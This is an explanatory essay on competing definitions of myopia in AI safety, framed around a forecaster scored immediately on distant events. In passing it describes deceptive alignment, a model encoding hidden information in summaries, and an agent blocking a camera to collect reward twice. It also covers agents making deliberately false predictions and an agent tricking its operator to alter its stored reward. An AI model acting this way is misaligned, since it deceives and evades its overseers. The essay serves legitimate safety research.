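# Is a forecaster of distant events myopic? Competing definitions of myopia in AI

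## What is an immediately scored forecaster, and why ask whether it is myopic?

In AI safety, a myopic system is one that attends to the task or reward in front of it and ignores later consequences. Several researchers have hoped that such a system would have no reason to scheme for later advantage, but they have never settled which aspect of the system has to be short-term. A good test case is the immediately scored forecaster, which predicts events that may be decades away but receives its score as soon as it answers.

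Suppose a water authority asks such a system in late 2026 whether a reservoir will run dry by 2060. The system answers 0.30, a 30% chance. Nobody will know the outcome for more than thirty years, unless the reservoir runs dry sooner. But people who train forecasting systems have several ways to score the answer immediately.

### How to score a forecast before the event

Most of them start from the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. An answer of 0.30 scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 if the reservoir runs dry and (0 − 0.30)² = 0.09 if it does not. An answer of 0.50 scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is the benchmark for a forecaster with no skill.

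The error is squared so that the system gets its best expected score, which is the lowest, only by reporting the probability its evidence supports. If that probability is q and the system reports p, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q. With q = 0.30, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 0.10 instead raises it to 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The argument assumes that the report does not affect the event, which is false for a self-fulfilling forecast, one that helps bring about what it predicts.

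Waiting until 2060 to check the reservoir and score the answer is unworkable for training, because a forecaster learns from thousands of scored answers, with a small adjustment after each batch. Even for ordinary news events, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) call waiting "too slow as a feedback loop" in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*.

One substitute is an old question about a distant event whose outcome is already known. The trainers show the system nothing later than, say, 1990, ask whether some other reservoir will run dry by 2024, and look up what happened. An answer of 0.30 has an error of 0.49 if the reservoir ran dry and 0.09 if it didn't, just as it would in 2060, but the trainers can calculate the error within seconds. That score applies only to the old answer, so the 0.30 about 2060 is never scored, and its accuracy depends on whatever skill the system learned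 from old questions.

Hiding the later data is the hard part. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The predictor, which is the model in training, receives only news dated up to a cutoff. A separate, frozen resolver determines the outcome from later news, without access to the forecast. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same arrangement. In one example, the model receives only articles published up to January 15 and must predict whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The questions themselves can still leak answers. When Chandak and colleagues had language models write questions from news articles, more than 40% of the selected questions still contained the answer, and a model trained on the unfiltered set became worse at forecasting.

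Trainers also face a tighter limit, because a language model's training text already covers most of the past and they have to use events that happened after that text ends. In Turtel and colleagues' data, the gap between question and outcome runs from days to several weeks. Training a model on thirty-four-year forecasts this way would require one whose training text ends around 1990, and such a model is much harder to obtain.

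Another substitute is the system's own later forecast. Suppose a dry winter passes, the authority asks again in spring, and the answer is now 0.40. The trainers treat 0.40 as the target for the earlier answer of 0.30, which gives an error of (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01. They then adjust the system so that it would give an answer closer to 0.40 in a similar position. The score comes a season after the forecast, but decades before the event. This method is called temporal-difference learning. Sutton (1988) explained it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecaster says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method raises the forecasts made on days like Monday without waiting for Saturday.

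Ordinary learning from outcomes changes the system's adjustable numbers by α(z − Pₜ)∇Pₜ, where Pₜ is the forecast at time t, z is the outcome, α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, and ∇Pₜ measures how each adjustable number affects the forecast. Sutton's simplest version replaces z with the next forecast, Pₜ₊₁, so the earlier forecast moves toward the later one and never the reverse.

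Learning from the next forecast can work better than learning from the actual outcome, as Sutton shows with a board game example. Long experience has shown that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A novel position then leads into it, and that one game happens to end in a win. A forecaster that learns from the outcome will rate the novel position as winning. One that learns from the next forecast will correctly rate it as bad, because that forecast is based on many games rather than one. This advantage depends on the later forecasts being reasonably accurate. In Sutton's scheme, the last forecast of each sequence is still compared with the real outcome, which keeps the earlier forecasts tied to what actually happens.

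The trainers can also score the system against a judge's present estimate. If a hydrologist or a panel answers the 2060 question with, say, 0.25, the system's error is (0.25 − 0.30)² = 0.0025. A prediction market can supply the estimate too, since people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price can be read as a probability. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) took the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on the market Polymarket and rewarded small language models for closeness to the current price, using a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to −0.42, where higher is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model from 2024, scored −0.62. Because the price was both the training target and the standard for evaluation, these scores measure agreement with traders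 rather than accuracy about the events.

Levy wanted to avoid the noise that comes from scoring a forecast against a single outcome. A one-in-six forecast that a fair die will land on six is correct, but it never gets the top score on any single roll. To measure the effect of this noise, Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and trained a model on either the number itself or a single yes-or-no outcome drawn with that probability. The model got about 75% of the answers right when trained on the numbers and about 65% when trained on the yes-or-no outcomes, the latter slightly worse than a model that had learned only the answer format. But judges introduce errors of their own. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that market prices may reflect thin trading, herding and participants'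 mistakes. Scoring against a judge also limits how accurate a forecaster can learn to be. If the evidence supports 0.40 but the judge says 0.25, the best-scoring answer is 0.25.

| What the answer of 0.30 is compared with | Squared error | When the score arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The reservoir itself | 0.49 or 0.09 | 2060 |
| The known outcome of an old question | 0.49 or 0.09 | At once |
| The system's later forecast of 0.40 | 0.01 | At the next forecast |
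| A judge's present estimate of 0.25 | 0.0025 | At once |

The errors in the lower rows are tiny because they measure the distance to another opinion. Opinions are closer to each other than to an outcome that can only be 0 or 1, so the smaller errors don't indicate a better forecast.

### Forecasters of this kind already exist

Training on old questions is the most active of these lines of work. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, on 5,120 past events. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the training lowered its Brier score from 0.247, barely better than answering 0.50 every time, to 0.179. A related model seven times the size scored 0.211 without the training.

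Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had the model search for its own evidence and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. They scored each forecast against the eventual outcome, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on their main test set. These scores are high because many of the questions have several possible answers and the score adds up the errors on all of them; spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model on about 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. It scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 on 265 questions, at 0.254 against 0.256. That difference is too small to mean much, but the small model cost about a twentieth as much to run.

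Training on outcomes failed in Levy's experiment, where the models settled into answering 50% to everything. In the thesis, Levy attributed this to the noise in single outcomes, but the results of Turtel, Ye and their colleagues suggest that scale and technique mattered more. Levy partly conceded this in a note of October 2026, which says that the outcome-based results were weakened by one step in the training algorithm that other researchers had found to harm forecasts.

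None of these training sets comes near 2060, but consistency checks can because they need no outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a forecaster's answers to logically related questions fit together. Suppose the reservoir system gives 0.30 to "dry by 2060" and, when asked separately, 0.60 to "not dry by 2060". These should add up to 1 but add up to 0.90, so a trader could bet against the system on both questions and profit whether or not the reservoir dries up. The paper measures inconsistency by the size of that guaranteed profit, which is about 0.011 for this pair, just over the 0.01 threshold for a failed check.

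Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but others were not very informative. They also built 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Chandak and colleagues measured consistency on questions resolving up to 2028 and found that training on about 52,000 questions from past news improved it by 44% on the trading measure and 19% on a statistical one.

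Consistency is limited as evidence because answers of 0.90 and 0.10 pass the reservoir check as easily as 0.30 and 0.70. It is also a doubtful target. When Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, the corrections did not carry over to other checks or make its forecasts more accurate. The easier checks may also no longer distinguish between models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested, among other things, whether a model ever gives bitcoin a better chance of passing $220,000 than $200,000, and most models did very well.

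Such systems now forecast about as well as expert people on questions that resolve within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual people still held the top four places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different test, with the caveat that its human forecasts date from 2024. But the spring 2026 round of Metaculus's contest used events that resolved between January and May of that year, and skill over five months is rather weak evidence of skill over thirty-four years.

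### Steps, episodes and rewards

The language-model forecasters described above are trained with reinforcement learning. The system produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. For a forecaster, the reward is often the negative Brier score, so that higher is better.

A step is one output of the system, and an episode is the series of steps over which training adds up reward. The people who design the training choose where steps and episodes begin and end. Turtel and colleagues treat a single prediction as an episode. Ye and colleagues treat each dated forecast as a step and the whole series of forecasts on one question as an episode. Designers can also treat every word fragment that a language model emits as a step. A single forecast, with the reasoning that leads up to it, may then take hundreds of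 steps, and the reward arrives only at the end.

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Training aims to maximize the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Suppose the water authority asks three times and the answers receive rewards of −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01. Counted from the first answer, the total is −0.14 at γ = 1 and −0.1125 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 it is −0.09, because only the present step counts. Reinforcement learning textbooks call a learner with γ = 0 myopic. The discount depends on the number of steps until a reward arrives, not on the number of years between a forecast and the event it predicts.

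Ye and colleagues write their objective as the undiscounted sum of rewards over all the dates in an episode, but in training, the adjustment for each forecast uses only that date's reward. In one version of their system, the model keeps a notebook from one date to the next. When notes improve a later forecast, the step that wrote them earns no credit.

Reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust the system, and the system does not necessarily end up wanting reward, or wanting anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) analyses the case in which a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some goal. Training shapes that goal only indirectly, through the behaviour that earns reward. Three forecasters could therefore earn the same scores in training but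 differ in their goals. The first just reports what its evidence supports and has no goal to speak of. The second aims for a low error on the question before it. The third cares about the reservoir in 2060 and forecasts well for the time being because bad scores would get it altered, a pattern that researchers call deceptive alignment.

### Why myopia looked like a safety property

The term took hold in AI safety in 2019, largely on the discussion forum LessWrong. An early use is in Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019). Corrigibility is a system's openness to correction by the people who run it. Hubinger's myopic agent considers only how best to answer the single question it has been given, without considering any long-term consequences.

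A system with goals for 2060 has a reason to acquire whatever would help achieve them, such as money, or a record of good behaviour that keeps its operators from retraining it. Researchers call such reasons instrumental, because these things matter only as means to the system's goals. If nothing after the present answer counts, a system gains nothing by preparing for the future. In 2020, LessWrong's short entry on myopia listed "a lack of instrumental incentives" as a safety property that a myopic agent might have.

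Prediction machines came into the discussion early. LessWrong's *Myopia* page lists three essays that Abram Demski wrote in September and October 2019, "Partial Agency", "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" and "Defining Myopia". A reader complained that the last essay never gave a definition. Demski replied that he was using the word to point at something he had not yet pinned down, and that any definition, his own included, was probably too hasty. In 2020 Richard Ngo used "myopic" to describe training with a discount factor of 0, and distinguished this from a trait of the agent's own thinking.

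The current version of the LessWrong page describes a perfectly myopic agent as one that works solely on the current query and does not attempt to influence future outcomes. These two conditions limit what the system works on and what it tries to affect, but they don't specify how far ahead it may think. This omission hardly matters for most tasks, but it does for the reservoir forecaster, which has to consider rainfall and water demand decades from now to answer the current query.

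Definitions of myopia fall into four families. A system with episodic myopia cares about nothing beyond the current episode, while one with per-step myopia cares about nothing beyond the score of the current step. A system with cognitive myopia does not think about the future at all. Definitions in the fourth family concern which consequences a system's choices respond to. The strictest of these, consequence-blindness, requires the system to choose each output without regard to any effect that the output will have.

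## Is it myopic if the limit is the end of the episode?

Berglund's *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on why an AI might come to care about the long term, uses the episodic definition, under which a myopic model cares only about the current training episode. If a forecaster answers one question per episode, each episode ends when the score arrives. The forecaster can reason at length about rainfall in 2060 and still be myopic, as long as it doesn't care what happens in 2060.

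Berglund's example is an AI that collects stamps and is rewarded each evening for that day's stamps. A myopic collector never gives up stamps today to have more tomorrow. Episodes are a concept from reinforcement learning, but Berglund suggests a parallel for models that learn only to predict text. If a model's performance determines which documents it sees next, the model could do badly on early documents to get easier ones later. A reservoir forecaster could do the same if its trainers chose new questions based on its earlier answers.

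### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) formalizes the idea with a theoretical agent called BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, m, and BoMAI chooses the actions that maximize the expected sum of that episode's rewards, r₀ + r₁ + … + rₘ₋₁, ignoring rewards from later episodes. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn 0.

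BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode is over. By then BoMAI has received every reward it is trying to maximize, so power over the outside world would not increase its reward. Suppose the reservoir forecaster is in this room and answers 0.30. The operator scores the answer before leaving to tell the water authority, so nothing the authority does in response can change the score.

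The agent can still think about the world outside the room. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced BoMAI to infer that an outside world exists, and to work out the effects of new cancer treatments if the operator supplies the data. An agent can therefore forecast 2060 and still be myopic in this sense. Its forecast may be inaccurate, however, because it has an incentive to be convincing, but to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference, and an operator in 2026 can tell very little about 2060.

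Cohen and colleagues also found a gap in their own argument. The computer stores each reward in a memory cell, and someone could alter that cell after the episode. An agent that took the stored number to be its real reward might try to trick the operator so that, once outside, the operator starts a process that would change the number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's experience fits this view of reward just as well as the intended one.

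Their remedy is to make the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells receives a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Tracking events outside the room should take extra cells, so a small β favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on a harmless model approaches 1. The proof assumes that the harmful models need more memory, and the evidence for this is only suggestive. BoMAI is also impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times.

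BoMAI's designers also write its objective directly into the algorithm, whereas a trained forecaster has whatever goal its training produces. Whether the forecaster is myopic therefore depends on which consequences can affect its training.

### The label and the incentive

In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that ends with a reward and that the trainers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode runs from the model's action to the last point at which its consequences can alter the training updates. Training directly penalizes a model for ignoring consequences within that period. If training lasts from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, but it may be much shorter.

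Calling each question an episode determines the intuitive episode, but not the incentivized one. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model whose trainers call each word fragment an episode. Training still rewards the model for computations that help it predict later fragments, so the incentivized episode is longer than one fragment. The incentivized episode can also be shorter than what the trainers call an episode. Ye and colleagues call a whole series of dated forecasts an episode, but the incentivized episode is a single date, because later rewards do not affect the update for an earlier forecast.

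Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a game in which an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The trainers call each day an episode. Training favors taking, even though a policy of giving earns far more over the whole run, because each update reflects only that day's choice. Taking earns today's agent one more point than giving, whatever yesterday's agent did. It gets 11 points instead of 10 if yesterday's agent gave, and 1 instead of 0 if yesterday's agent took.

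Carlsmith was unsure whether a surprisingly good day might still reinforce giving. A short calculation suggests that on average it does not for the simplest policy-gradient methods, which make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. Let π(a) be the probability of action a. The update multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a), the change in the model's adjustable numbers that makes the chosen action more likely. The agent receives the inherited 10 points whichever action it picks today, so their average contribution to the update is 10 × Σπ(a)∇log π(a). This equals 10 × ∇Σπ(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The inherited points do make learning noisier.

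### Experiments on whether agents sacrifice reward for later episodes

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. They trained the agent with a discount factor of zero, so that only the present reward counted. The rewards were as follows.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
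|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A training method passes the test if its agents mostly defect, because that means it has not taught them to give up points now to gain more later.

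REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed, with almost no cooperation. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners while each one continues its ordinary training. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners were ranked by their reward in the last round of the interval. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated, even though their ordinary training still had a discount factor of zero.

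Some cooperation survived even when the interval was a single round, so that the outer loop's horizon was no longer than that of the inner training. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 0.5, and the outer loop copies it over a neighbour. In the next round the neighbour defects for the first time and earns 0.5, while the original defector earns −0.5. The outer loop then overwrites one defector with the other, and the three cooperators survive. When the outer loop was a version of REINFORCE that summed rewards over the interval, cooperation appeared only with intervals longer than one round.

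Q-learning failed the test even without an outer loop. It keeps a running average of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average, though in the experiment it explored at random 10% of the time. If the previous action were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the agent would defect. But cooperating looks better because the agent tends to repeat its previous action, so cooperating usually follows cooperating and earns 0, while defecting usually follows defecting and earns −0.5.

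The habit can sustain itself. An occasional defection after cooperation earns 0.5, which raises the average for defecting until the agent switches to defecting. Repeated defection then earns −0.5 each time, so that average drops and the agent goes back to cooperating. In 10 of 30 runs, agents cooperated most of the time, typically in 80–90% of rounds, and the averages for both actions stayed close to −0.07. The pattern continued when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

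This result required a special starting point, with an artificial memory of having defected for a reward of −0.5 and a first round that followed cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect, and even with it, two-thirds of them did. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect long-term behaviour from Q-learning in general.

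Another of their tests is closer to forecasting. A model predicts two random quantities that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now but removes the other quantity's entire variance from the error later. Ordinary gradient descent produced honest predictions, while population-based training with many learners often produced false ones. A reservoir forecaster would do the same if it gave a worse answer today to make next year's questions easier.

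They then simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both its readers' interests and which readers stayed. Population-based training improved the recommender's predictions sooner, but also changed the readership faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so a test on a weak model could miss it.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. They moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's sacrifice went to whichever learner came next. In the two small tests, this brought cooperation and false predictions down nearly to the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one round. It did not help with the news recommender.

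There seems to be no published direct replication, but two papers offer related theory. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners playing against themselves can learn to cooperate under broad conditions. Unlike Krueger's agents, though, these learners can observe the last round and respond to it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) studies learners of this type when the reward depends on the learner's own policy. It proves that such a learner can settle on a policy only if its actions are the best available given that it follows that policy. Steady cooperation fails this condition in Krueger's game, because an agent that has just cooperated would earn more by defecting. This fits the experiment, in which the cooperating agents kept slipping into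 defection.

*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, a later post by one of the original authors, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on language models but reports no results. The test was designed for training methods, and a finished model would first have to learn what counts as reward. Explaining the game in a prompt would make the result hard to interpret. The author prefers to train the model further on the present reward alone, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the model is dangerous. But the model may recognize the test from its training data, and a commenter objected that a model that cooperates might only be imitating someone who plans ahead.

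Outer loops also arise outside experiments. If a company trains twenty versions of the reservoir forecaster, uses each for a year and keeps the one with the best record, it selects for anything that improved that record, including early answers that made later questions easier. Researchers do something similar when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith thinks this informal selection is too weak compared with gradient descent to matter much, while Berglund leaves the question open and recommends experiments.

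### When the supervisor predicts the consequences

In all these cases, a consequence has to occur before it can affect the training. Carlsmith also considers a case where a supervisor predicts the consequence. Suppose a model acts at time t1, its action yields some gold coins at t5, and the trainers update the model at t6 based on the number of coins. The incentivized episode then extends to t5. Suppose instead that a supervisor predicts at t2 how many coins will arrive at t5, and the trainers update the model at t3 based on that prediction. If the prediction is perfect, this update is identical to the one they would have applied at t6.

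Carlsmith grants that one could plausibly say the second episode also lasts until t5, but he chooses not to. His definition counts only causal sensitivity, where the consequences happen first and then influence the update. Even a perfect prediction of the consequences does not lengthen the episode. Two training runs could therefore apply the same updates and produce the same model, yet have incentivized episodes of very different lengths.

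Whether this affects the reservoir forecaster depends on how its trainers score it. The problem does not arise if they use old questions. The other reservoir had run dry or survived by 2024, before the system answered, so the answer cannot change what happened. The score depends on a real outcome but not on any consequence of the forecast, so the incentivized episode ends once the score is applied.

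A judge's present estimate usually gives the same result. If a hydrologist puts the chance at 0.25 without seeing the system's answer, the score reflects a prediction about the reservoir but not the answer's effect on it. Carlsmith's hard case requires a judge who takes the answer into account. Suppose the hydrologist reads the 0.30, expects it to persuade the authority to build a pipeline, and lowers the estimate to 0.10. The error rises from 0.0025 to 0.04 because the hydrologist expects the forecast to change what happens in later decades. By Carlsmith's rule the episode still ends at the score, though it would last until 2060 if predicted effects counted too.

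Scoring against the system's own later forecast makes the episode longer even by Carlsmith's rule. Suppose the authority hears the answer of 0.30 and restricts water use over the winter, and the spring forecast is then 0.35 instead of 0.40. The first answer has reduced its own squared error from 0.01 to 0.0025 by changing what happened. The incentivized episode therefore lasts at least a season. It can be longer still, because trainers also adjust the spring forecast towards the summer one, and so on. Over many similar questions, the earliest forecasts come to reflect information about later events. If the trainers only replay old news, the episode isn't lengthened in this way, because the earlier answers can't change the later evidence.

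### Does it matter that the consequences are only predicted?

Experiments give some reason to treat predicted and actual consequences differently. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method in which the reward for each step may include an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be later, but never the observed result. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its present state and reward, but not later ones. This includes an incentive to mislead the overseer. A forecaster could likewise gain by swaying its judge before the score arrives and still be myopic by the episode definition.

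In one experiment, a language model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used the summary to decide on the loan. The data were constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. It stopped doing this when the reward for the decision was no longer applied to the summary step.

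Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of a model make the decision and used the result to score the summary, and the hidden nationality reappeared. The trainers were still optimizing one step at a time, but each step's score now depended on what followed from it. An overseer who instead predicts the result will reward only strategies whose benefits they can foresee.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked another of these experiments, in which an agent can block a camera to collect a reward twice. The experiment's released data confirm the published figures of 91.5% cheating under ordinary training and 0% under MONA, but Heath did not repeat the full training. In Heath's own small runs, the best agent trained with a learned overseer never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. That agent seems to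 have learned too little to cheat or to succeed. Researchers still have few measurements of how fast MONA's protection weakens as approval comes to depend more on results.

However, this protection depends on the limits of the overseer's foresight, which can improve even if the order of events stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, expect the decision to earn a high reward, and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the trick before it had any effect. The causal rule would still count the episode as short, but training would again favour the strategy that MONA was meant to exclude. Oesterheld (2019) reaches a related result about agents that seek an overseer's approval. If the overseer scores actions by their expected value, the agent's behaviour may reflect the overseer's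 way of weighing consequences more than its own.

Carlsmith's exclusion is therefore a stipulation, though a useful one. As long as predictions are imperfect, it marks a real difference in what a model can learn, and that difference shrinks as predictions improve. Carlsmith warns that trainers could use short episodes to produce a model that pursues long-term results. In that case, he notes, how far ahead the model looks depends on the supervisor's evaluations rather than the length of the episode.

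The supervisor's imperfect foresight keeps MONA's agents from learning obscure tricks, but it also leaves more room for unintended goals. A supervisor may be able to tell that a company will probably be thriving in three years, but not whether it will have done serious harm along the way. Scores based on such predictions don't distinguish a model that wants the success without the harm from one that is indifferent to the harm.

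By the episode definition, the immediately scored forecaster is myopic in its training incentives if its trainers use old questions or a judge who ignores the effects of the answer. If they use its own later forecasts on live questions, the limit is a season or more away. If the judge considers the effects of the answer, the forecaster is myopic only for those who accept Carlsmith's stipulation.

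Even with this limit, the forecaster is myopic only if its trainers meet some other conditions. They must not rescore old answers when better information arrives, since revising a 2026 score in 2030 makes the incentivized episode four years long. They must also keep earlier answers from affecting later questions, or use a training method that gives no credit for such effects, and they must not choose between versions of the forecaster by their long-term record. Even then, the forecaster would fail Berglund's definition, which concerns what the system cares about, if training happened to leave it with a goal that outlasts the episode.

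## Is it myopic if the limit is a single step?

A system with per-step myopia cares only about its score on the current step, even if more steps follow in the same episode. In training, this corresponds to a discount factor γ of 0, which reduces the return for step t, rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, to rₜ.

A forecaster that answers one question per episode passes this test trivially. It receives only one reward, so its return is r₁ and its training is the same whether γ is 0, 0.5 or 1. Calling it per-step myopic adds no information beyond the fact that it answers once per episode.

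The definition matters once the forecaster answers a series of questions. Suppose the water authority asks about the reservoir today and about irrigation tomorrow. The evidence supports 0.30 for the reservoir, so an answer of 0.40 adds (0.40 − 0.30)² = 0.01 to today's expected error. But if the forecaster answers 0.40, the authority will settle its irrigation policy overnight, which makes tomorrow's question easier and cuts the expected error there by 0.10. Answering 0.40 instead of 0.30 therefore changes the return by −0.01 + 0.10γ, which is a gain of 0.09 at γ = 1 and a loss of 0.01 at γ = 0. The forecaster gains whenever γ is above 0.1, so it can have a reason to answer 0.40 even if it discounts the future heavily.

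If both questions fall in one episode, episodic myopia allows a forecaster to shade its answer, but per-step myopia does not. If they fall in separate episodes, neither definition allows it. Setting γ to 0 removes the benefit of shading from the return, but some training algorithms can still produce non-myopic agents, as happened with Krueger's Q-learning agents.

### A predictor trained one step at a time

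Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a training scheme that depends on per-step myopia and produces a kind of forecaster. The scheme trains two models, a market maker M and an adversary Adv, with a human's help.

In the reservoir example, suppose the human is a hydrologist. M first predicts the probability the hydrologist will give at the end of the procedure. Adv then writes an argument meant to move the hydrologist's probability as far as possible from M's prediction. M reads the argument and predicts again, Adv writes another argument, and so on until M's predictions stop changing. The hydrologist then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability. After training, the developers discard Adv and keep M, which should by then be able to predict immediately what the hydrologist would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

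Each model has a separate loss for each step. M's loss measures how far its prediction at that step was from the hydrologist's final answer. The further Adv's argument moves M's next prediction, the lower Adv's loss. Suppose M predicts 0.30, then 0.50, then 0.42, and the hydrologist's final answer is 0.40. With squared error, M's losses would be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0004. Adv's two arguments move the prediction by 0.20 and 0.08.

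The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market. In the analogy, a trader has $30 and can influence an event, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.30. If the trader can raise the probability to 0.60, $30 buys 100 contracts with an expected value of $60. If the trader can only lower it to 0.10, $30 buys about 43 contracts against the event at $0.70 each, with an expected value of about $38.57. Either way, the trader earns more by moving the probability further from the price. A stable price therefore suggests that nobody has a profitable manipulation left. In the training scheme, arguments replace manipulations, and the hydrologist's belief replaces the event.

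M's target lies in the future, because the hydrologist has not yet read the arguments when M makes its first prediction. Hubinger still calls the objective per-step myopic, because M is supposed to minimize only the loss for its current prediction. It should never make a worse prediction at one step to get a better one later. The trainers can't calculate the loss until the hydrologist has answered, but they then assign it to the step that produced the prediction. By this standard, neither the date of the target nor the date of the scoring matters, even for a forecast about 2060.

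Hubinger notes in a footnote that M's prediction can affect its own target, because Adv chooses its arguments in response to that prediction. M could therefore learn to steer the hydrologist towards a belief that is easy to predict. Hubinger wants M to predict as if its answer had no such influence, and relies on a separate check to make sure M does so.

### Why a single step might be easier to check

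Adv needs to be myopic for a different reason. Hubinger noticed that his scheme resembles an older proposal by Katja Grace for buying the truth from a liar, in which the buyer pays whenever the liar's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that this would fail, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. A per-step myopic liar has no reason to save anything for the next payment, so it should immediately hand over everything that pushes the buyer in its chosen direction.

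Hubinger counts this requirement as an advantage because he thinks that almost every training scheme needs some kind of myopia and that the per-step kind is easier to enforce. He compares it with debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A debater has to plan several turns ahead to win, so developers can only require it to ignore other debates. If they looked inside the debater, they would find multi-step planning and would have to work out whether it stops at the end of the debate. A per-step myopic model should contain no such planning, so Hubinger argues that developers would only need to detect whether any exists.

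In his scheme, a human does this checking during training, using tools for inspecting a model's internal computation. M helps by answering the human's questions about itself and the other model, and the training penalizes signs of non-myopia.

The argument is plausible for the models of 2020, which usually answered straight away, but weaker for the reservoir forecaster. A good forecast for 2060 may depend on how the water authority will plan its investments, so the forecaster may have to represent multi-step planning without doing any of its own. Current forecasters also write out long reasoning before they answer. If the whole forecast counts as one step, that step includes plenty of planning, such as deciding what to look up first, and the inspector again has to find out where the planning ends.

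### Objections and later versions

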